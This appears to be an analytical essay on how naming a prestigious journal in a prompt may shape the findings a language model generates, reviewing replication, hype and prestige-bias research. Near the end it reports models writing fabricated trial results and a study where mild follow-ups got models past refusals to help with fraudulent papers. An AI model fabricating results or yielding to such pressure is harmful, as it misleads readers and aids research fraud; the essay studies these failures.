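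ReproSci, one of the few comparable studies in laboratory biology, followed up some 400 claims about the immune system of fruit flies. Later work was more likely to contradict claims published in high-impact journals. However, rival laboratories have more reason to test a famous claim, so it has more chances to fail. *Scientists investigate 400 biological cold cases*, an account from EPFL, the Swiss university behind the project, reports that problems were most common when the researchers came from outside the field or joined the study opportunistically. If high-impact journals publish more papers of that kind, the journal's name is a proxy for the authors' inexperience.

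Psychology has also changed since the studies behind most of these figures. Bogdan (2025), in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, examined 240,355 articles published from 2004 to 2024 and measured the share of each article's significant results that were only just significant, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. A well-designed study with 80% power would put about a quarter of its significant results in that range. A much larger share suggests small samples or selective reporting, and results in this range have replicated much less often. In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, Bogdan writes that top journals used to publish weaker results on average but now publish stronger ones. The median sample in social psychology has also grown, from about 80–100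 participants to about 250.

The second premise may therefore have been true of psychology in 2008 and false in 2024. If a model was trained on papers from both periods, which kind it imitates could depend as much on the date in the prompt as on the journal. Strong p-values don't prove that a claim is true, since a large study with a flawed design will produce them too.

### The case for prestigious journals

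The agreement between impact factor and expert opinion that Brembs describes concerns the reputations of journals, and experts find individual papers much harder to judge. It therefore gives limited support to most scientists' belief that better journals publish better papers, although people who read these papers for a living are unlikely to be entirely wrong.

Dougherty and Horne recount two experiments in which peer review produced inconsistent decisions. In one, Peters and Ceci took 12 articles that psychology journals had already accepted, changed the authors' names and submitted them again. Most were rejected, with reviewers citing serious errors in method. In the other, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent a sample of submissions to two separate panels. Its decisions scored 60% on a scale where 0% means no arbitrariness and a pure lottery would score 78%. Studies comparing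 expert ratings of papers with citation counts have also found weak or inconsistent links.

If acceptance is partly random, reviewers can't be selecting very effectively for either rigour or surprise, which is a problem for both the journals' defenders and their critics. The invented journal in the previous section, which was 20 times as likely to accept a surprising positive result as an ordinary one, would be an extreme case of selection for surprise.

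Retractions are the best-known evidence against top journals, but the defence is stronger here. The most prestigious journals retract the most papers for their size. Defenders reply that famous papers have more readers, who catch more mistakes, so a high retraction rate reflects closer scrutiny. Brembs concedes that retractions, which cover only about 0.05% of the literature, can't settle the question, but doubts that scrutiny explains much. Brembs argues that more readers should also mean more citations, yet journal rank accounts for only about 20% of the variation in citations, compared with nearly 80% of the variation in retractions.

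That comparison may be unfair. Retractions are so rare that researchers can really only relate them to rank journal by journal, and averages over whole journals tend to correlate much more tightly than individual papers do. So the scrutiny explanation is still possible, and it is safer to leave retractions out of the argument. The studies of power, effect size and reporting errors don't have this problem, because they examine published papers whether or not anybody complained about them.

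Some direct evidence also favours the prestigious journals. Besides the two medical studies, Brembs cites one finding that higher-ranked journals publish fewer papers with duplicated images, a common sign of error or fraud in biology. Top medical journals also have the advantage of publishing large clinical trials.

A top mathematics journal can prefer surprising theorems with little loss of reliability, because a mathematics paper contains its own evidence. If the proof is valid, the theorem is true, however surprising, and an expert (or a computer, if the proof is written in a suitable formal language) can check it line by line. Mathematicians do make mistakes, and long proofs of famous results are harder to check than short proofs of minor ones. But mathematics has no equivalent of an honest study that finds an effect by chance, which was the source of the false positives in the earlier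 arithmetic.

However, journals may not check even the claims that can be checked. In crystallography, researchers build computer models of molecules, which others can partly check against known distances between atoms. According to Brembs, the average models in *Cell*, *Nature*, *Science* and two other high-ranking journals were significantly worse than the average for all journals, even on a measure that allowed for the difficulty of the work.

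### Do top journals prefer surprises?

The first premise, that prestigious venues select for striking claims, has been studied less than the second, perhaps because the journals openly say they do this. They have plenty of submissions to choose from, since Brembs's *Corrigendum* (2018) to the review puts acceptance rates at the most prestigious journals below 10%.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from the 2015 psychology project, whose participants rated how surprising each original finding was. Dougherty and Horne found that these ratings rose weakly with journal impact factor. The studies came from just three journals, each covering a different part of psychology, so the pattern may simply reflect social psychology being more surprising than research on memory. More surprising findings also tended to replicate less often. The Bayes factor for this second result was inconclusive,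 but the result agrees with other studies in which findings that seemed improbable beforehand replicated less often.

Journals well below the top tier also commonly prefer novelty. *Do Neuroscience Journals Accept Replications?* examined the published policies of 465 neuroscience journals. Only 28 said they accept replications. Another 40 discouraged them by stressing novelty, and three rejected them outright. The median impact factor was nearly the same for journals that welcomed replications (2.3) and those that discouraged them (2.4).

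The same goes for positive results. In 200 of the papers that SCORE sampled, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 90% of the reported results were statistically significant. If nearly all the results in most journals are positive, the share in *Nature* can't be much higher. A prompt that names an ordinary journal would then bias a model towards positive results about as much as one that names a famous journal, so leaving out the famous name would do little to remove the bias.

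### Promotional wording

Overselling is a separate fault from being wrong, and a language model can copy it more easily, so the question of whether prestigious venues publish more promotional papers needs its own evidence.

In *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 136,615 abstracts from *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* (a journal of the US National Academy of Sciences) published between 1991 and 2023. They counted how often the abstracts used any of 139 promotional words, such as "unprecedented", "enormous" and "alarming". The average was 0.86 per 100 words, or about one and a half per abstract. This is lower than the journals' reputation for hype might suggest, and the count includes a few words that were probably meant literally, such as "stellar" in astronomy abstracts.

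Each additional percentage point of promotional words in an abstract (about two more words) was associated with between 9% and 14% more citations a year, depending on whether the analysis allowed for factors such as subject, year and number of authors. The words may not have caused the citations, because scientists have good reason both to call an important discovery important and to cite it. But the result suggests that neither readers nor journals penalize this language much.

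The study includes no lower-ranked journals, so it can't show that prestigious ones are more promotional. The nearest evidence is in earlier work that Stavrova and colleagues cite. Peng and colleagues found that grant proposals with more promotional language were more likely to lead to papers in high-impact journals. This links the style to the venue only through the authors, who may also be better at choosing topics or getting papers past editors. Another study found that papers in *Science* have used fewer hedges (words such as "may" and "suggests") over the past 25 years. Hedging has also declined in biochemistry, and promotional words have become more common across several fields since 1965, so the change in *Science* seems to be part of a wider trend.

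Finding out whether a claim is overstated requires comparing it with the evidence. Counting words like "unprecedented" isn't enough, because they are sometimes accurate. Shinohara and colleagues made this comparison for reports of psychiatric trials and found that 30% of the abstracts exaggerated relative to the full text. A model trained on many more abstracts than full papers would learn the exaggerated version.

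The trend also appears in machine learning. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted what they call sensational language, meaning words that play up things like a paper's novelty, importance or scale. The rate in NeurIPS abstracts rose from 1.10 such words per 100 in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024.

For comparison, Rangarajan and Krishnan ran the same count on 2.8 million arXiv papers and 24.5 million biomedical papers from the PubMed database. The rate in arXiv papers outside machine learning rose much more slowly, and the gap widened faster after 2022, when AI writing assistants became widely available. They suspect that the assistants amplify hype, though the timing alone can't prove it. If they are right, some of the promotional prose in recent papers came from language models, and newer models are learning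 it from those papers.

The comparison is between machine learning and other fields, so it doesn't isolate the prestige of NeurIPS. Ordinary machine learning papers on arXiv might have become just as sensational. The 1.69 also isn't comparable with the 0.86 for *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS*, because the 0.86 is an average over three decades in which this language was becoming more common.

### How the premises fare in different fields

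The evidence is so uneven that a single verdict on prestigious venues would be misleading. The ratings below compare them with other venues in the same field.

| Field | Do they favour striking claims more? | Are their claims less reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric genetics | Probably | Yes, in older studies |
| Psychology | Probably, but weakly measured | Slightly, in older papers; perhaps the reverse now |
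| Other social sciences | Plausible | Unknown |
| Neuroscience | Plausible | Similar or slightly worse |
| Laboratory biology | Plausible | Somewhat, but other explanations remain |
| Clinical medicine | Plausible | Little sign of it |
| Machine learning | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mathematics | Plausible | Unmeasured, with little reason to expect it |

The entries marked "plausible" are based mainly on journals' stated preferences. There is no good evidence in any field that top venues use more promotional wording than other venues, but there is good evidence that such wording is becoming more common and correlates with higher citation counts.

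The magnesium prompt names *Nature Medicine*, a journal in one of the fields where the second premise has the least support. A real trial in that journal might well be more trustworthy than one in an obscure journal, because it would probably be larger. A prompt for a paper on a newly discovered gene for depression, in a leading psychiatry journal of the early 2000s, would be much less likely to produce a reliable claim. In both cases, the journal's name can help or hurt only if the model has learned from its training text how that journal's papers differ from others.

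## What a model learns from the name of a venue

The third premise is that a model trained on the scientific literature has learned which kinds of claim go with which venues. It could learn this most easily if every document in its training data began with a label naming the source. Some researchers have trained models this way, and their work gives an idea of how much a source name can affect a model's output under conditions much more favourable than typing "*Nature*" into a chatbot.

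### Training on labelled text

Suppose a developer puts the journal's name in front of every clinical trial in the training data. Training then pushes the model to give a high probability to the text that actually follows each label. If a share q of a journal's trials report success, and the model gives success a probability p after that journal's label, its average penalty is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

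A model's average penalty in training is lowest when the probability it gives each outcome matches how often that outcome appears in the texts. With the invented figures from the first section, a well-trained model would give a reported success a probability of 90% after the journal's label and 60% after the thesis label. It would have learned p(text | source), the probability of a text given where it appeared. The penalty doesn't depend on whether any of the treatments worked.

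Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce trained an early large model of this kind, *CTRL* (2019). Every passage in its 140 gigabytes of training text began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or the name of a Reddit forum. For general web pages, the code included the web address. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a horror story under one code and a positive four-star review under another.

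Made-up addresses worked too. After a cnn.com address ending in "star-spotted", the model wrote about a rare astronomical object. After an address with the same ending at etonline.com, an entertainment site, it wrote that someone had seen the actor Winona Ryder in New York. The CNN story was believable and mentioned a real supernova, SN 2014J, but it wrongly credited the discovery to NASA's Spitzer telescope. An astronomer and some students in London had found it. These are hand-picked examples, and the paper doesn't measure how often the codes had such effects.

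The same model can also estimate which source a sentence probably came from, since p(source | text) is proportional to p(text | source) × p(source). A science forum was among the top three sources for both "Global warming is a lie." and "Global warming is a real phenomenon.", and a conspiracy forum was also in the top three for the first. Keskar and colleagues warn that the ranking doesn't show whether a sentence is true, because the model learns only which statements go with which sources.

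Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, added a proper comparison by training two models on the same web text. For the first 90% of training, one model saw each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the text. The other never saw these labels. The researchers then put invented addresses in front of test questions, such as factquizmaster.com before a science quiz. Average accuracy over ten tests rose from 56.7% to 57.2% in the labelled model and from 55.7% to 55.8% in the ordinary one. Each test used about 1,000 questions, so chance might explain even the larger gain.

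Some effects were clearer. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the address of a real trivia site raised the labelled model's score on a common-sense test from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. Wikipedia's address made both models' writing less toxic, with a larger effect on the labelled model. A source name in the prompt therefore changed the tone of a model that had never seen labels, but it had almost no effect on that model's accuracy.

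The labels also helped training just as much when Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string. The benefit apparently came from marking which documents belonged together. But factquizmaster.com doesn't exist, so it can only have worked through what its words suggest. The name "*Nature*" could similarly affect a model in two ways, through what the journal's papers have in common or through the prestige associated with the name.

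Labels also have to be fairly specific. In the same study, web endings such as "org" helped less than full domains, and *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only fine-grained labels sped up training. For journals, even a full domain may be too coarse. *Nature* shares nature.com with *Scientific Reports*, which accepts technically sound papers whether or not they are important, so a model trained with only the domain as a label would learn a mixture of the two.

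Some current models are trained on documents with real labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes adding a line before each training document that gives its type (such as "Paper" or "Web"), language, subject area and source. Most leading developers publish little about their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell how, if at all, a developer labelled *Nature* papers.

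### Why a typed name is weaker than a label

Training a model with labels can make it worse at handling text without them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They used artificial text so that they knew exactly what each label meant. They built 32 grammars from five two-way choices and used them to generate strings of symbols. During training, half of the strings had labels giving some or all of these choices, and the other half had blanks in place of labels.

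The label-trained models predicted text much better when the researchers supplied labels at the time of use. Without labels, they were no better on average than a model that had never seen any, and on short prompts they could be far worse. Given a five-symbol prompt, the model trained without labels wrote a grammatical continuation 81% of the time, and the model trained with full labels never did. Given 25 symbols, both succeeded more than 80% of the time.

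The formula from the first section explains this. It weights what each kind of document would say by how likely that kind is. Labels make it easier for a model to learn how each source writes, but they also give it less practice at recognising a source from the text, which it has to do when there is no label. A model trained with real journal labels might therefore imitate *Nature* very well when the developer's label is present, but do worse than an ordinary model when a user types only a title and the journal's name. Higuchi and colleagues used small models and meaningless symbols, though, and the disadvantage may be much smaller in English, where a few words reveal a lot about the source.

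In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same sum, with Wikipedia and Reddit as the two sources, to explain a weakness of ordinary prompts. They write that the model's belief about the source "belongs to whoever writes the context", so a few sentences that sound like Reddit can push the model towards writing like Reddit. Similarly, a title that sounds like a school science project could cancel the effect of naming *Nature Medicine* in the prompt.

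Their remedy was a model called Mancelle-3B, which receives 844 features of the coming text's content and style through a separate channel that the text can't alter. None of the tests involved journals, but they compared the channel with typed instructions when an opponent added text designed to cancel a requested theme. The channel kept 92% of its effect, while instructions typed into two stronger ordinary models kept 26% and 19%. A model about the size of Mancelle-3B, given extra training in following such instructions, kept 85%.

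A journal's name also doesn't reliably mark the journal's own papers in ordinary text. "*Nature Medicine*" appears at the top of those papers, but also in reference lists, CVs, press releases and advertisements for supplements. Many copies of *Nature* papers don't carry the journal's name, because the authors posted them online before any journal had accepted them.

Naming a source in a prompt can still have some effect on an assistant. *According to* (2023) told ChatGPT to answer using only information attributable to Wikipedia, and its answers then overlapped more with Wikipedia's text. But that prompt specified where to get information, and Wikipedia makes up far more of the internet than any journal does.

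An assistant may take a journal's name as an instruction about style. People who ask for a text "for *Nature*" usually want its tone and layout, so post-training probably encourages assistants to provide them. Researchers also use venue names this way. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) prompted models to write abstracts for a leading machine learning conference in an academic style that was "not too promotional". An assistant that obeyed would use less hype than the conference's real papers do. An assistant's output may therefore be a poor guide to what the underlying model learned about a venue.

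### Style, merit and selection

A model could learn three things from the name *Nature Medicine*. It could learn a house style, and write that magnesium "markedly" improves memory. It could learn to treat the name as a sign of merit, and give the trial 4,000 volunteers, which makes the result seem more believable. Or it could learn that the editors chose the paper partly because the result was surprising, which is a reason to believe it less. Only the third would help a reader correct for this selection.

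*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, to rate how strongly articles in different journals worded their claims. The differences between journals mostly followed their subjects. Claims were weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in mathematical and other formal fields. *Fractal and Fractional* and *Electronics* had unusually few hedges, perhaps because a proof needs no "may" or "suggests". A model could learn a confident tone from patterns like these, but that tone would reflect the field more than the journal's rank. In the magnesium prompt, the title already identifies the field, so the journal's name adds less information.

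There is stronger evidence that models treat a prestigious journal as a sign of merit. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models to score fictional applicants for research jobs, graduate places, loans and grants. The applicants had identical credentials, except that they came from either MIT or the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador, and had published in either *Nature* or *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, a little-known open-access journal. The average scores out of 10 were:

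| | *Nature* | Little-known journal |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | 7.97 | 6.23 |
| University of Guayaquil | 7.82 | 5.69 |

The journal made an average difference of 1.94 points and the university 0.34, a ratio of 5.7. That ratio depends heavily on the journals chosen. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache call the contrast extreme, and Leyva-Vázquez edits the little-known journal, as the paper discloses. Neutrosophic logic is an unusual subject, so the models may have marked applicants down for the topic as well as the venue. A paper in *Nature* is also evidence that someone is a good scientist, though not that they will repay a loan. The experiment shows that models recognise the name and reward it, but they didn't have to judge or write any findings.

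Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, came closer by having GPT-4o-mini review ten real papers with the journal's name removed. They attached invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or two lesser-known state universities, and collected 402,500 responses. The same paper got lower quality scores when its author came from a lesser-known university, in the physical, biological and social sciences. The effects on recommendations to reject were smaller and mostly not robust. The study tested the names of universities, not journals, but it shows a prestigious name changing how a model rates an identical text.

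The closest test of whether a venue's prestige affects how models judge claims found almost no effect. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false statements, with or without an invented citation. The citations named 480 venues in four tiers of prestige. Each model's error rate varied by only 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points across the tiers, and no model's rate rose or fell steadily with prestige. The presence of a citation mattered much more, as adding one to a true statement raised the error rate by 3 to 22 points.

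Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, were tested in both this study and the one on applicants. A paper in *Nature* raised an applicant's score by 2.9 points with Claude and 0.9 with Llama, but neither model's accuracy on the cited statements varied steadily with the journal's rank. Apparently a model can treat a journal as evidence about a person without treating it as evidence for a claim. However, most of the statements were answers to quiz questions, which a model can check against what it learned in training. It can't do that with a new finding, so the journal's name might have more influence there.

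Models distinguish between broad kinds of source. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), when two sources disagreed about a fact, 11 of 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to social media users and other individuals. But models may not distinguish in the same way between a famous journal and an obscure one.

Language models also learn something about what top journals accept. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) had a model score finance papers from their text. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely (a rise of 2.9 percentage points) to appear in one of the top three finance journals within two years. Neither the authors' reputations nor the model's memory of the outcomes explained this. The useful information came from the model's assessments of correctness and exposition, so it seems to have learned to associate these journals more with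 merit than with surprising results.

It is harder to test whether models discount claims that have passed through a selection filter. The best evidence concerns *spin*, wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 abstracts from cancer trials in which the treatment had shown no significant benefit on the trial's main measure. Each abstract had an original version with spin and a rewrite without it. For example, one original described the treatment as "at least as effective" as its rival, and the rewrite described it as not more effective.

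Twenty-two models rated the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10 and gave the spun versions an average of 3.38 points more. For human experts in an earlier study, the difference was 0.71. Yet the models could often recognise spin, with an average accuracy of 67% (guessing would give 50%) and 97% for the best. When a prompt made them look for spin before rating the treatment, the difference fell to 1.14 points, so many of the models had relevant knowledge that they didn't use until prompted. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The abstracts also carried no journal names, so the study can't show whether "*Nature*" would make a model discount an abstract's claims more or less.

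Information about selection wouldn't necessarily help a model write a better paper, because its task is still to predict the published text. Doubts about the result would belong in a different document, such as a critical commentary or a failed replication. A model can therefore reproduce the effects of selection in the papers it writes and still give a sensible answer when asked whether a finding is likely to be true.

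### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes the venue in a prompt and compares the generated findings with real results. An experiment could do this with several hundred clinical trials from a public registry, where researchers record their methods before they have results. The registry would supply each trial's title and methods without the outcome. The comparison should include the real results of every trial in the sample, even those that no journal published, because published results alone would reflect the same selection by journals that the experiment is testing.

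All the trials should have finished after the model's training data ended. A late publication date isn't enough. Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could name who wrote six of their ten papers. The journal had published all ten after the model's training cutoff, but earlier versions and news coverage had already circulated.

The model would then write a results section and abstract for each trial many times over, with everything in the prompt fixed except the venue. The versions should include:

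- no venue at all
- several leading medical journals
- several ordinary journals in the same specialty
- an invented journal with an impressive name.

Using several journals in each group would avoid the applicant study's problem of using one odd journal to represent all obscure ones. The invented journal would distinguish the effect of knowing a real journal's papers from a general response to prestige. The experiment should use a base model, an assistant and, if possible, a model trained with genuine source labels, since a journal name typed into the prompt may affect each differently.

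The simplest measure is how often the model reports that the treatment worked. For each trial, that share can serve as a forecast, scored by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Suppose 40% of the real trials succeed and the model can't tell which. In the magnesium example, naming the journal raised the probability of a positive result from 75% to 88.5%. Applied to every trial, that change would worsen the score from 0.36 to 0.48, compared with 0.24 for always forecasting 40%.

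Effect sizes need a similar comparison. Individual trials are noisy, but comparing the model's effect sizes with the real ones, averaged over a complete set of trials, would show whether the model exaggerates and whether it exaggerates more when the prompt names a famous journal.

Hedging is harder to assess, because confident wording can be justified when the model has just invented a strong result. A second round could therefore hold the results constant too and have the model write only the abstract. The *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework* offers a way to score these abstracts, in which a judge model sees two abstracts of the same paper and picks the one that overclaims more. In this test, the judge must not see the venue.

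The model's findings should also be compared with the trials that the named journal published. If 90% of those trials had positive results, a model that writes positive results 90% of the time under that journal's name is predicting the journal's results well, even if it predicts trials in general badly. This comparison would distinguish a model that has a mistaken idea of the journal from one that accurately reproduces the journal's selection of results.

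| What changes when the prompt names a leading journal | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The typed name has little influence on that model's findings |
| Only the wording, which becomes more confident | The model has learned a house style, and the main risk is overstated findings |
| More positive results, larger effects and worse forecasts | The argument against prestigious prompts is right for that model |
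| Larger samples, more modest effects and better forecasts | The name works as a sign of merit, and using it helps |
| The same things as when the prompt names the invented journal | The model is responding to prestige in general |
| Something, but only in the model trained with genuine labels | The training text contains the association, but a typed name is too weak to bring it out |

If nothing changed, either the third premise or the fourth would be false for that model. Researchers could find out which by showing the model real abstracts without the journals' names and asking where each one appeared. If it assigned the striking results to the leading journals, it would have learned the association without applying it. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) already provides part of the material for such a test, with 1,520 short research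 pitches from eight fields, each labelled with a journal tier. However, a pitch describes an idea for a study, not what the study found.

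## What a model writes when no study has been run

When a predictor continues the magnesium paper, it reaches the heading "Results". Published results sections almost always give the number of volunteers, the difference between the groups and a p-value, so the predictor has to make these up, because nobody has run the trial.

### One draw from many

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the possible texts as a branching tree and any output as a single path through it. They use the game of 20 questions as an example. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, plays the game and gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates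 that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits, because it had not settled on one at the start.

Regenerating the results of the magnesium trial would similarly produce a different trial. These four invented results are all of a kind that a model might write:

| Sample | Volunteers | Gain in memory score | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 212 | 1.9 | 0.6 to 3.2 | 0.004 |
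| 2 | 640 | 0.8 | 0.1 to 1.5 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 148 | 2.6 | 0.9 to 4.3 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 395 | 0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 | 0.56 |

Someone who sees only the first sample reads that the gain is 1.9 points, give or take 1.3. That margin is also made up, since it describes the chance error in a trial that never took place. The model's uncertainty about what such a paper would report shows up only in the differences between the rows, and most users generate just one row. Setting the software to always pick the most likely token hides this uncertainty completely, because the model then writes much the same paper every time.

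### Why a better predictor would still invent

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a good predictor will produce false statements even if its training data contains only true ones. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. People often post sentences like this, so a good predictor has to give them a reasonable probability. This is useful in a phone keyboard, which should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a model writes such a sentence from scratch, the sentence is almost certainly false, because there are far more possible lunches than actual ones.

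The proof applies to models that are *calibrated*, which means that their probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to the pieces of information in a model's output. Their result is roughly:

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data − miscalibration − small corrections

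The share of facts that appear only once in the training data is a standard estimate of how much the data missed. A calibrated model has to reserve some probability for the missing facts. Nothing in the training data distinguishes them from plausible falsehoods, which are far more numerous, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods. If half of all posts about lunch appear only once, about half of the lunches the model describes will be fictitious.

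The result is better at explaining why models invent facts than at predicting how often a commercial model will do so. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a version with weaker assumptions gives no guarantee once the training set is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala also exempt arithmetic, which a model can work out from rules, and the titles of published papers, which it can learn because they usually appear in many places. Search tools offer a practical remedy for invented references, although no tool can retrieve the results of a trial that nobody has run. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, tested 100 references from dedicated academic search tools and found that these tools almost never make references up, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to check each citation.

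The proof assumes that the model writes without a prompt, so the magnesium prompt is a harder case than any it covers. Kalai and Vempala mention separately that a prompt such as "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named" may have no true continuation. A prompt for the results of an imaginary trial may have none either. The model could truthfully break off and say in its output that it doesn't know, but they point out that this is unlikely when the training text contains no such retractions. Even if the model had complete and accurate information about magnesium's effect on memory, it would have to make up the number of volunteers who dropped out, because there was no trial.

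### A 30% chance and a 95% chance

Suppose a model has learned everything in print about a new drug and gives it a 30% chance of working. Suppose also that 95% of the trial reports a certain journal publishes on similar drugs are positive. The model can answer 30% if a user asks for the probability that the drug works, but if the user asks for the journal's paper on the drug, the model will write a paper reporting success about 95% of the time.

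Both answers can be accurate, because the first is about the drug and the second is about a document that the journal selected for publication. Suppose there are 1,000 drugs of this kind, 300 of which work, and each is tested in one trial with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. Of the 300 drugs that work, 240 get a positive result. Of the 700 that don't, 35 get one by chance. That makes 275 positive trials and 725 negative ones. If the journal publishes 20% of the positive trials and 0.4% of the negative ones, it publishes 55 positive trials and about three negative ones, so about 95% of the trials it publishes are positive.

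The gap between the two answers comes entirely from the journal's preference for positive trials. If it published positive and negative trials at the same rate, a good predictor would write a positive trial only 27.5% of the time. If it favoured positive trials by 20 to one instead of 50 to one, the figure would be about 88%.

A real positive trial in this journal is good evidence that the drug works, even after such heavy selection. Of the 275 positive trials, 240 tested drugs that work, so a reader who finds one should raise their estimate of the chance that the drug works from 30% to about 87%. A generated report can look exactly the same, but it should leave that estimate at 30%, because the model wrote it in response to a user's request and not because a trial succeeded. People have good reason to trust a positive trial over an expert's hunch, and that habit will mislead them when the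 report is generated.

Generating more papers doesn't solve this. A thousand samples would contain about 950 successes, which would give a more precise estimate of what the journal would print but no better estimate of whether the drug works. The 30% may also be wrong, but it is an estimate of whether the drug works.

### ChatGPT and the 50 titles

In the closest test so far, Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of ChatGPT the titles of 50 real papers and asked it for abstracts in the style of leading medical journals. The titles came from *Nature Medicine*, *JAMA*, *NEJM*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet* in late November and December 2022, more than a year after ChatGPT's training data ended. Each request included a link to the article, but ChatGPT couldn't open it, so it had to write the results without seeing them, much as it would for a study that didn't exist.

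ChatGPT invented the data every time, but its patient counts still correlated with the real ones. Researchers often publish a trial's planned size years before its results, so ChatGPT may have seen a few of the numbers. The correlation shows that a model can learn what size of study goes with a title, but not that it can predict what the study found.

Four members of the research team then each read 25 abstracts, knowing that some were real and some generated. They took 16 of the 50 generated abstracts (32%) for real and 7 of the 50 real ones (14%) for fakes. They called the ones they suspected vague and formulaic, though some of their clues, such as unusual spellings, had little to do with the science. A detection program did better, missing 14% of the generated abstracts and wrongly flagging 6% of the real ones at its best setting. Ordinary readers, who have no reason to be suspicious,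 would probably miss more than the team members did. Today's models also write much less vaguely.

Five of the generated abstracts are public, and all five report a statistically significant main result. One describes 314 Covid patients, all in intensive care, but reports that vaccinated patients were less likely than unvaccinated ones to be admitted to intensive care (47.0% versus 63.2%, p = 0.002). The result is presented in the usual form, but it makes no sense if every patient was in intensive care.

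Five examples are too few to establish a rate, and the real papers may have been just as positive. Gao, Howard and colleagues didn't score the direction of the findings, so we can't tell from their study whether ChatGPT wrote too many positive ones. They used only leading journals, so we also don't know whether naming a less prestigious journal would have changed the results. And they kept only one reply per title, so we can't tell how much the invented findings would have varied.

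### Fabrication, overstatement and deceit

All 50 of those abstracts contain fabricated findings, but the findings aren't necessarily overstated. An overstated finding goes beyond its evidence, so a reader can correct it by checking the data. If a real trial found a gain of 0.3 points and the abstract calls magnesium a breakthrough, a reader can see the exaggeration in the results table. A fabricated finding has no data behind it, however modest the wording. The fourth magnesium sample above reports a small gain that could easily be chance, but it is as fabricated as the other three.

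Checking a generated abstract for exaggeration can be falsely reassuring. The model makes up the numbers first and then writes a conclusion to fit them, so the two will often match.

A fabricated finding can be close to the truth. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), a test of how language models respond to research misconduct, includes the case of a researcher who runs out of money after 95 of 100 rounds of training an AI model. Accuracy has almost levelled off, so the researcher wants to work out the last five figures from the trend and report them as measurements. The figures would probably be nearly right, but they would still be fabricated, because a reader would take them as evidence that the trend continued when the researcher had only assumed it. A results section that a language model writes when no study has been run has the same fault, and the trend it relies on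 is usually much less reliable.

Whether the model is lying is a different question. Shanahan and colleagues list three reasons a person might say something false: an honest mistake, an intention to deceive, or a tendency to make things up. They think only the third applies directly to a language model, which in their view has no beliefs of its own to be honest or dishonest about. That fits a base model continuing a paper, which is doing what it was trained to do and isn't trying to convince anyone that magnesium works.

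The phrase "making things up" suits current assistants less well, because many of them write out their reasoning before they reply. It seems too mild if an assistant writes in its reasoning that the trial doesn't exist, then presents the trial's results as fact. Usually, though, the deceit starts when a person passes the text off as a real study. Tay reports that the preprint server arXiv now bans authors for a year if their papers show clear signs of unchecked AI output.

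### Asking an assistant for an invented paper

An assistant can also refuse, and several tests in 2026 measured how often assistants do. Alemi and Ginsparg tested 13 models, in work reported by *Nature* and reprinted in Scientific American, and found that a simulated user could get past a refusal with replies as mild as "can you tell me more". Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant, and xAI's Grok models and the early GPT models were the least. But the test counted useful information as help, as well as finished papers, so the results don't show how often a model would write a whole paper.

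Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports simulated conversations with users who ranged from a curious amateur with a theory about quantum physics to someone who wanted fake data and a fake institutional affiliation. Anthropic instructed the simulated users to leave all the ideas and work to the model. In one of 90 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 started producing content that someone could use for fraud. According to Scientific American, the figure for Grok-3 was over 30%.

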